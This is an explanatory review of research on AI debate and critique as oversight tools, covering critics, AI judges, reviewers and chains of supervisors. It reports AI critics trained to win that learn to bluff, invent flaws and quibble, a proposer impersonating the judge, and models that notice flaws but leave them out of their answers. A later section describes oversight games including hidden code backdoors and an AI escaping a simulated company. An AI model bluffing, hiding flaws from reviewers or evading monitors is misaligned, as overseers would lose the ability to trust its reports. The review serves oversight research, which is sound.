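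The researchers also tried rewarding the critic based on the answer key, while keeping the proposer fixed. In one version, the critic had to say whether each solution was correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The critic's arguments may have rarely changed the judge's verdicts, or those verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from.

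The first version shows that the model could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so at least some of the spurious critiques in the main experiment may come from the reward rather than an inability to check the mathematics. The second version makes rewarding honest critics look less promising as a fix, because persuading this judge of the truth was apparently harder to learn than persuading it that a solution was wrong.

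### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Training | Best-of-*n* | Training |
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Mostly within the debaters' ability | Solved in 5% to 60% of attempts | Just under 67% solved at the start |
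| Length of critiques | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs | 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer if there is a rebuttal | Critic, or proposer if there is a rebuttal |
| Effect of optimizing the critic | Judge rejects many correct solutions | No measurable change in accuracy | Judge stays reliable, but critic quibbles and bluffs |

Speaking last can't explain the Qwen result by itself, because the critic also speaks last in Google DeepMind's main setup. The critic has an advantage there too, because it sees the solution before it writes and can tailor its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack in advance. But the longer Qwen format also gave the critic a second turn after the proposer's only reply, and the ambush depended on that turn.

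Length is a more plausible explanation. When Google DeepMind removed its word limit, its critic also came to dominate the debate, even though the models and the kind of problems were the same as in the successful runs. No other difference is supported by such a close comparison. The length explanation also fits research on political persuasion, in which AI lost its lead over coached human debaters once the researchers limited it to human length and speed.

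The judge's strength also matters. The Qwen critic's tactics worked more slowly on the stronger of its two judges, and the Gemini critic bluffed more when its judge could no longer reason. Stronger judges might therefore allow longer critiques, although no study has tested the trade-off between judge strength and critique length.

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems, pointing out that Qwen had little left to learn about the MATH problems. They think this is why its researchers restricted the length of its reasoning. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so bluffing earns more reward than checking, as in the example with 70% correct answers. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind's proposer was right about three times in four at its best, and its critic still learned to quibble instead of conceding.

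Training Qwen with 100-word critiques, or the Gemini model on the easier MATH problems, would help separate these explanations. Repeating the Qwen runs would also help, since chance may account for some of the difference.

### Does a dishonest critic matter?

Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic may not be a problem, because after training, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the best possible case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a critic that lies is doing its job as long as its attacks teach the proposer to give correct answers. Arcadia Alignment similarly argues that the judge's verdicts only have to be informative on average.

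The results so far give this view some support. Proposers improved against both the Qwen critic that condemned everything and the Gemini critic instructed to mislead. A hostile critic may even set a useful standard, because a solution has to be very clear to withstand its criticism.

But Kenton and colleagues were disappointed with their own critic. They had hoped it would argue like a determined lawyer, but it used capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Such attacks give the judge no information about where an error might be. They also forced the researchers to impose the word limit, which may have excluded good critiques. A dishonest critic can therefore make the answers worse indirectly, even if nobody reads its critiques after training.

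If the verdicts get bad enough, the proposer also stops learning. In the Qwen experiment, the rewards for correct and wrong solutions still differed enough for it to learn. In Google DeepMind's runs without a word limit, the difference was evidently too small. Developers can tell these cases apart on mathematics because they have the answer key. On a task without one, they would see only that the critic wins most debates, which could mean that most of the answers are wrong or that the critic is fooling the judge.

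A bluffing critic is a bigger problem if developers want to keep using debate after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest sometimes running a full debate on a deployed model's work to catch bad behaviour. The critic from training would be the natural choice for this, but it has learned to object to almost everything. Its objections would be poor evidence that anything was wrong, and people might start to ignore them.

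The last concern is that rewarding cheating could affect the model as a whole. Kenton and colleagues value debate mainly because it could stop training from rewarding misbehaviour. They worry that a model that often gets away with cheating on tests could come to act as if the ends justify the means. The same worry applies to their critic, which was rewarded for inventing flaws and is the same model as the proposer. Using separate models would avoid this but take about twice the memory.

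So far there is no evidence that the habit of writing unsound rebuttals spreads to other behavior. The proposer didn't become less accurate, and it impersonated the judge far less than a proposer without a critic. But the researchers measured its accuracy on mathematics, where a wrong answer is easy to detect, and they did not test whether the trained model was more willing to mislead people in other situations.

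## Can a model's critique mislead the reviewer it is meant to help?

A model's critique can mislead a reviewer even if the model wasn't rewarded for winning. Critiques help people find more real flaws, but they also point to flaws that don't exist, and no opponent answers them. The critics in this kind of oversight are trained to imitate human critics or to write critiques that people rate highly. This encourages bluffing less than training a critic to win does, so most of their false objections are probably mistakes.

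### Help with finding flaws in summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every flaw they could find in short summaries and rate each summary from 1 to 7. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some people worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. The same model wrote some of the summaries, people doing their best wrote some, and people who deliberately hid a flaw wrote others.

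People who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws. They copied many of these from the model and edited only 15.3% of the ones they copied. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries and rated them 4.9 on average, while people working alone found fault with 54% and gave an average rating of 5.6.

People who see many critiques may accept some invalid ones, so they may rate a summary lower than they should. The researchers therefore asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check the results. People with the model's help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone. The writers considered 71% of the critiques from people with help valid, and 73% of those from people without it.

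The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed, but the total number rose. People with help reported 0.96 valid critiques per summary, compared with 0.62 without help, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Help therefore added roughly one invalid critique for every two valid ones.

That trade-off is worthwhile if the summary is bad and someone checks the critiques afterwards. But every summary in this check had a hidden flaw, so we can't tell from the figures how often a critique persuades someone to reject a good summary. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

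### Missed bugs and invented bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critiques of computer programs. They trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that quotes parts of a program and comments on each.

The researchers paid programmers to add subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug, so that they would have known flaws to work with. The programmers tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings. CriticGPT was therefore learning to please its raters, but most of them knew where a real bug was. Raters who had a known bug to look for also agreed with each other more than raters who didn't.

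CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, and ChatGPT without CriticGPT's training did so even more often.

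One critique by CriticGPT contains a valid objection and a bad one. The task was to open a file only if it was in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked only that the file's location began with those characters, and the valid objection was that a file in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. The bad objection was that the program opened files only for reading, which "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". Nobody had asked for a program that could change files, and read-only access is usually safer.

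A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Suppose each comment has a 30% chance of naming the real bug and a 20% chance of naming an invented one, independently of the other comments. Going from one comment to four then raises the chance of catching the real bug from 30% to 76%, but it also raises the chance of including at least one invented bug from 20% to 59%. If the program has no bug, the extra comments can only mislead the reviewer.

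McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. Their search method forces the model to quote another passage of the program and comment on it, keeps the two most promising critiques, and repeats this for four rounds. It then picks the one of the 28 resulting critiques with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of quoted passages.

Raising λ makes the critiques longer, so they catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best training data, because comparing settings would require collecting data and training a separate model for each one.

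### People and critics together

In another test, human reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments, often deleting some and occasionally adding their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's, with fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone could achieve at that level of thoroughness under any setting of λ. The reviewers screened out some of the critic's mistakes, but their critiques still contained more false or trivial complaints than those written by people working alone.

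A better critique doesn't necessarily lead to a better verdict. The researchers tested verdicts directly on hard programming problems by showing each reviewer two programs, one that passed the hidden tests and one that failed. Reviewers had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and couldn't run either one. Seeing a critique of each program did not significantly help them.

The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't find the bugs. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to each problem but sampled only one critique of each program. They also used an early critic without the search method, so a stronger one might have helped. Still, this test is closer to a debate than their others because the critic also had to comment on correct programs. It is the only one that measured how well critiques helped people reach correct verdicts.

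McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated as flawless. When CriticGPT's critique described a problem, a second rater read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the claimed problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters saw no critique, they judged only 6% of "flawless" answers that harshly.

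The critic probably found many real errors, but the 24% and 6% figures aren't directly comparable, because only the 24% is limited to answers the critic had singled out. There was also no answer key, so some of the second raters may have been persuaded by a false objection.

### Flaws that a model notices but doesn't report

A critique can also mislead by leaving out a flaw. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether models notice problems that they don't put into words, so they compared three abilities:

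- **Generation:** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Detection:** the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique:** the quality when the model also criticises both answers, and a person keeps the one with the less serious valid criticism.

Suppose one answer in each pair is good and the other is flawed, so choosing at random would pick the good one 50% of the time. If the model scores the good answer higher 80% of the time, but a person who reads its critiques picks that answer only 65% of the time, the gap between detection and critique is 15 points. The model's scores reflect some information about which answer is better that its critiques don't give the person in a usable form. Convincing objections to good answers would also widen the gap, because they would lead the person to choose the flawed answer.

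For summaries, the models were better at detection than at critique, and the gap was no smaller for larger models. Results on four artificial tasks were mixed. Detection was better on a logic puzzle, but critique was better on addition and reading comprehension. Critique can do better because the model can guess at a flaw and let someone else check it.

A gap doesn't always mean that the model has identified a specific flaw. It might mark down a summary because the writing style resembles a careless worker's, without detecting what is wrong with it. McAleese and colleagues also found cases where the critics did better than detectors, which were separate models they trained to detect whether someone had altered a program. In the 10% of cases where the best detector was most confidently wrong, the critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time.

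Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes it easier to see when they notice a flaw but don't report it. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave models requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. For example, one user asks which of two weight benches can support them and their weights, but doesn't say how heavy they or the weights are. Three AI judges checked whether the model noticed the problem in its reasoning and whether it mentioned it in its final answer.

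Across 31,172 responses from seven models, the reasoning mentioned a problem about 24,600 times, and the final answer left it out in 26.9% of those cases. The omission rate was 20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 26% and 31% for the other six models. For requests with missing information, such as the one about weight benches, the rate was 73%.

Not all of these omissions are failures, since nobody had asked the models for a critique and a reasonable guess is sometimes more useful than a question. But someone who sees only the final answer can't tell that the model was guessing. The models also seem to leave real faults unmentioned more often than they raise false objections. In a comparison of 400 faulty requests with corrected versions of the same requests, the final answers of eleven models pointed out 49% of the faulty premises and objected to only 0.55% of the corrected requests.

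### When the author is also the critic

A model that misunderstands a problem may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its own answer. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems and comment on each step as it went. Its last comment also includes a verdict on whether the final answer is correct.

The model first learned to imitate GPT-5's critiques. At that stage, it approved 98.8% of its correct answers but caught only 11.4% of its wrong ones. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward it both for solving problems and for judging its final answers accurately. Afterwards, it approved 89.8% of correct answers and caught 42.6% of wrong ones.

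Suppose 40% of the model's answers are correct, which is close to its average after the first stage. At that stage, an answer it approved would be right only about 43% of the time, and one it rejected would be wrong about 93% of the time. After reinforcement learning, those figures would be about 51% and 86%. The training therefore made the model's approval more informative, but it also raised false rejections from 1.2% to 10.2% of correct answers, and the model still missed most of its own errors.

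These results don't show whether the model missed its errors because it couldn't recognise them or because they were its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) separates these explanations by comparing how models respond to the same errors in their own output and in someone else's text. The average "blind spot", roughly the share of errors a model can correct in someone else's text but not in its own, was 64.5%. It was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

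The models often had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. A possible reason is that some models have seen few training examples of writers stopping to correct a mistake, so they rarely do so unprompted.

Stronger models can have this problem too. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark the wrong steps in explanations of audio recordings. Of the six models that judged both their own explanations and those of others, four were worse at judging their own. These included Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best open models overall. The other two were better at judging their own.

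Self-criticism may explain only part of the difference. The remaining mistakes in a strong model's explanations may be subtle enough to fool any critic, and Saunders and colleagues found that larger models' summaries were harder to criticise. Comparing how well different critics judge the same explanations would help separate the two causes.

### Adding errors to good critiques

The most direct way to measure the harm from bad critiques is to deliberately make good ones worse. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with critiques of video descriptions in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. In their normal procedure, a model describes a video, a trained person writes a critique, and the model uses the critique to write a corrected description. The researchers then train another model on all three texts.

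For the experiment, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro make the human critiques inaccurate, incomplete, or unconstructive. Suppose a description says that a man is wearing white, and the critique correctly says he is wearing black. The inaccurate version says he is wearing blue, the incomplete version doesn't mention the error, and the unconstructive version says only that he isn't wearing white. If the description was already right, the inaccurate version adds a false objection.

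The researchers trained a model on each set of critiques and tested whether it could tell the corrected description from the original:

| Critiques used in training | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Human, with a second person checking | 89.8% |
| Human, before the second check | 73.1% |
| Correction removed from the critique | 67.2% |
| One mistake left out | 56.6% |
| False point added | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without seeing the video | 44.5% |

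Random guessing would score 50%. Training on critiques with a false point was about as bad as training on critiques from a model that had never seen the video, and worse than training on critiques that left something out. But the three kinds of damage to the critiques may not be equally severe, so the experiment doesn't prove that an invented flaw is generally worse than a missed one. The experiment also groups wrong corrections with objections to correct descriptions, and only the objections are spurious critiques.

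A bad critique can also mislead a stronger model revising its answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 answer difficult science questions, then revise each answer after reading a critique from a much smaller version of Phi-4. Accuracy nevertheless rose from 50.5% to 52.0% with one attempt at each question. With 16 attempts, the share of questions it got right at least once rose from 83.8% to 90.4%.

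The researchers then looked for critiques that had led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. When they found one, they gave it to the model on every attempt at that question. With four attempts, the model solved 68.2% of the questions, compared with 74.7% without any critique. With 16 attempts, the difference was only half a percentage point. This measure misses some of the harm, because a question counts as solved even if only one of the 16 attempts is right.

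Even the worst critiques did not always make results worse than no critique. With the worst critiques, the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 88.0% of tasks in a test of following precise instructions, compared with 77.8% without critiques. Being able to revise its answer may have helped the model more than the bad advice hurt it.

### Review of papers and code

AI reviewers of scientific papers both miss flaws and invent them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that nobody had shown them. Summaries of earlier research in *HalluPeer* (2026) and *FLAWS* (2025) describe similar problems, including claims that the reviewed paper doesn't support and superficial criticisms that could apply to almost any paper. Such generic criticisms are particularly hard to refute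 because they don't point to anything the authors can check.

False objections are easier to count in code review. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on programs whose correctness the researchers had audited. The reviewers rejected 10.6% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they also had to explain the verdict, and 16.0% when they had to explain it and propose a fix. The last increase may be because asking reviewers for a fix makes them look for something to fix. They accepted only about 1% of defective programs.

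A false rejection rate of 16% can mean that most rejections are wrong. If 900 of 1,000 programs are correct, the reviewers would reject 144 correct programs and about 99 defective ones, so about 59% of their rejections would be wrong. When they give only a verdict, the share would be about 49%.

An earlier study reported far higher false rejection rates, 41.9% for verdicts alone and 60.7% for verdicts with explanations and fixes. In both studies, asking for more than a verdict made false rejections about one and a half times as common. Unreliable answer keys may partly explain the gap between the studies. In a further check of 2,082 pairs of verdicts, false rejections fell to 3.7% and 5.9%, and the researchers concluded that many of the rejected programs really were defective.

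There is less evidence on how often people accept false objections. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI code reviewer that OpenAI uses because models write more code than people can check thoroughly. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). The developers designed the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs.

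In a talk about the same system, Trębacz (2025) reported that more than 80% of programmers' reactions to it were positive. But people can like a comment, or change their code because of it, even when it is wrong. The same model writes and reviews code, so it may miss mistakes that it would make itself. Trębacz warned that programmers might rely on the system too much.

Programmers elsewhere have been more sceptical. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) compared several AI review tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Programmers changed their code after 60% of valid comments from people, but after only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI, depending on the tool. They may have ignored this good advice because the same tools had given them too much bad advice. The least experienced programmers acted on the AI's comments five times as often as the most experienced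 ones, although they are probably the least able to recognise a false objection.

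## Do further rounds of critique correct earlier errors?

The hope behind recursive critique is that when a false objection misleads one reviewer, a second reviewer who checks the objection might correct the error. Wen and colleagues start from the common view that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They reason that checking a critique should likewise be easier than writing one, and that the same should hold at every level above. They compare this to a manager who assesses subordinates' reports without redoing their work. A higher-level reviewer can also compare two texts, which people tend to find easier than judging one text on its own.

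### People reviewing people

To test this, they recruited 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, to answer 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some people answered directly, some reviewed two answers, and others reviewed two critiques. In two subjects there was a third level of review. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Subject | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
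|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | – |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | – |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | – |

Accuracy rose at every level, and people at the higher levels were more confident and mostly took no longer. But a critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much total effort as five direct answers. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took similar effort.

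Critiquing the critiques beat a vote among direct answers in every subject, by 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points. It beat a vote among first-level critiques by only 4 points in mathematics and at most 2.6 points in three other subjects, and tied with it in Chinese reading. One question is worth 1.6 points, so most of these smaller leads amount to one or two questions. The experiment is good evidence that a critique helps, but weak evidence that critiquing the critiques helps more than collecting extra critiques and voting.

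Nobody in this experiment was trying to mislead anyone, either. A fresh reader may find the annotators' honest mistakes easier to spot than an argument that training has shaped to persuade.

### People reviewing models

The same people then reviewed the work of two Qwen2.5 models on harder questions, which the models answered better than they did. The models wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and a person gave the final verdict. The percentages of correct verdicts were:

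| Model and subject | Person alone | Reviewing answers | Reviewing critiques | Reviewing critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen 72B, mathematics | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 7B, English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen 72B, English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People who reviewed the models' answers were 1.6 to 7 points more accurate than the answers they reviewed. This is the study's most encouraging result, because these people were worse than the models at answering the questions.

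The steady improvement stops after that. In three of the four settings, people did worse with critiques of critiques than with plain critiques, and in the fourth they did worse with critiques than with answers. These drops are between one and three questions and could be chance, but so could several of the gains. The results don't clearly show that a third level helps people supervise a model.

### Models reviewing models

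When models filled every role, critique usually did little to improve on their first answers. On harder mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose slowly, from 31.7% to 35.9% over three levels of critique. On difficult science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 2 model rose from 19.7% to 24.4% with one level of critique, then fell to 22.6%.

Wen and colleagues also sorted the reviews by how many of the reviewer's two inputs were right. Qwen reached the right verdict at least 97% of the time when both were right, between 52% and 56% of the time when one was right, and less than 2% of the time at every level when both were wrong. When both were wrong, Gemma reached the right verdict 13.6% of the time at the first level, 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third.

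These reviewers mostly repeated whatever the level below had agreed on. Once both critics had accepted an unsound argument, further levels almost never recovered the right answer.

These are small models from 2024. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports more hopeful results for weak reviewers. It compared eight models' answers and critiques with the opinion of a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with its verdict on 95.3% of critiques.

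This supports the idea that critiquing is easier than answering. However, agreement can be high because most cases have the same verdict. If 95% of the answers under review were wrong, a critic who rejected everything would also score 95%. Any mistake both models make counts as agreement too.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, and one objection is enough to stop a flawed answer. If their errors are independent, all three miss the flaw

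0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of the time. If they all miss the same flaws, the figure is still 20%, and the second and third reviewers add nothing.

Real reviewers are likely to fall in between. Suppose 10% of flaws are invisible to all three reviewers, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but together they miss 10.1%. Adding a hundred more reviewers of the same kind would only bring this down to 10%. A model that learned which flaws were invisible could produce them more often, which would raise the share that gets through well above 10%.

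Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites research which found that independently written programs run side by side did not fail independently. Safety engineers call the share of a component's failures that have a common cause its beta factor, which is one half in the example above.

Extra reviewers also raise more false objections. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of correct answers, and one objection is enough to reject an answer, three reviewers will reject about 27% of correct answers.

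Recursive critique is meant to avoid this by having each level check the objections from the level below. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of flawed answers and 10% of correct ones, and each reviewer above upholds 80% of sound objections and 20% of false ones. Two such reviews reduce the share of correct answers rejected from 10% to 0.4%, but they also reduce the share of flawed answers caught from 80% to 51%, because each review dismisses some sound objections.

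That calculation assumes that a false objection has an independent chance of fooling each reviewer. If whatever convinced the first reviewer also convinces the others, the objection survives every round. In the worst case, the final reviewer still rejects 10% of correct answers, and the chain has lost more than a third of the sound objections.

### Reviewers that miss the same things

AI reviewers make many of the same errors, even when they come from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one given by most of 100 people.

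All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. Kohli converted the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 votes. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than about 2.6.

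The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Some pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may be a defensible minority reading, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. In a similar test on choosing the better of two chatbot responses, the panel's votes were also equivalent to only about two independent votes.

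The overlap seems to grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured it in 130 models. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

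If those two models agreed in this way on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. More capable models were more similar to each other, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on almost every question that both got wrong.

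Similarity also affects how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. When the same questions were multiple choice, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

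A reviewer that shares the author's misconception may therefore approve the error and object to the correction. However, strong models gained more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes, which may help explain why Jin and colleagues' small critic could improve a stronger model's answers. These are all correlations, because nobody has yet made one model less similar to another without also changing what it can do.

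Even an ideal method of choosing among models can't give the right answer to a question they all get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found such questions in open-ended mathematics, coding and science. It found almost none in multiple-choice tests, including one that used the same science questions. With 67 models and four options, at least one model will usually pick the right answer. Most debate experiments also give reviewers a short list of answers, so they may make shared errors look rarer than they would be in open-ended work.

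### An objection that turns into a fact

*Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) shows how a correct critique can still mislead the next stage. Its system looked for proofs about an open problem in error-correcting codes, which protect messages from damage in transmission. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed each attempt presented as complete, and all three had to approve it.

Another model read the attempts and the reviews and saved useful results in a library for later attempts. Some reviews showed that an attempt failed by working out what its assumptions implied. One of these implications was that a quantity *p* would equal 3/7. The model saved this as a plain result, without mentioning that it came from a refutation.

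Of the 93 results added to the library, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts, and about 12% of the library's answers to later provers cited at least one of these 24. The researchers did not measure whether this introduced errors into any later proof. The model that filled the library was careful about proofs, and took very little from attempts that the researchers had told a prover to make up. Nobody had designed a similar test for critics.

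The reviews show the value of using different reviewers and the danger of requiring them all to agree. Gemini approved three of the twelve attempts, each of which claimed to solve the problem, and GPT rejected all three. A system with Gemini as its only reviewer would have announced three solutions. But no expert checked these attempts, and a second review by Gemini might also have rejected them.

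In ten of the twelve cases, Claude's review failed for technical reasons and the software recorded a rejection, so no proof could have passed. The records looked the same as if three reviewers had found fault with the proof.

### Discussion among equals

Multi-agent debate ends in a vote instead of a judge's verdict, but it shows how models respond to each other's reasoning over several rounds. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into ten different groups of three. The models answered, read each other's answers and reasoning, and revised their own twice.

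On common-sense questions, all ten groups were less accurate after the discussion than if they had voted on their first answers. Seven groups did worse on a broad test of knowledge, and four did worse on school mathematics. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral models.

More models changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member of the group agreed with it, and models that had kept their answers despite disagreement in the first round were more likely to change them in the second. Telling models they would be scored only on correctness did not help.

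More rounds of debate don't correct earlier errors. *Debate or Vote* (2025) tested small Qwen models over five rounds on seven tasks. Accuracy fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic, from 54% to 49% on arithmetic, and from 77% to 73% on school mathematics. Almost all of the loss on arithmetic and school mathematics came between the first and second rounds. Accuracy on the other four tasks changed by about a point or less. The paper treats discussion as a martingale, meaning that expected accuracy stays the same from one round to the next, but these models did worse than that on formal logic.

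All of these models are small and old by current standards, and no one rewarded them for exposing errors. The results still suggest that a model can treat a majority's repetition of a claim as a reason to believe it.

### Reviews that stop at the part

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a different problem with newer models. In one task, Claude models built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't meet both goals, so the models had to choose how much weight to give each.

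A single agent put more weight on catching sepsis than a team of nine copies of the same model, with one manager splitting the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a 59 percentage point smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

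The researchers then required every coder to get a reviewer's approval. They tested dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and reviews by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped with some models but not others.

Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. Those that did discover it were less likely to try to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents across the five models, although this is a statistical association. These differences explained much less of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles.

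The most reliable approach was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The extra responsibility led the team to run the program and look at what it did, which approving each of the eight parts separately had not.

### Chains of supervisors

Another way to add levels is to use a trusted model to supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They had more than a dozen models play four games in which one player, the Guard, tries to catch or resist another, Houdini.

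They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A player who is 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in eleven. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from a public chatbot ranking. They then calculated how often the best possible chain would succeed when the final Houdini was 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability:

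| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find and vote out a hidden impostor | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely above chance, and it looks far better than the others only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. However, stronger judges did better at debate, while stronger debaters were no better at deceiving judges. In Backdoor Code, extra strength helped Houdinis more than Guards, mainly because stronger Houdinis produced more faults that worked, rather than faults that were harder to spot.

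Adding steps narrows the ability gap at each step, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard is 400 points better at the game than a Houdini of the same general ability, ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability, and the final Houdini is 800 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability. Oversight then succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 25% with two and 33% with four. With eight steps, the rate falls to 27% because there are more chances to fail.

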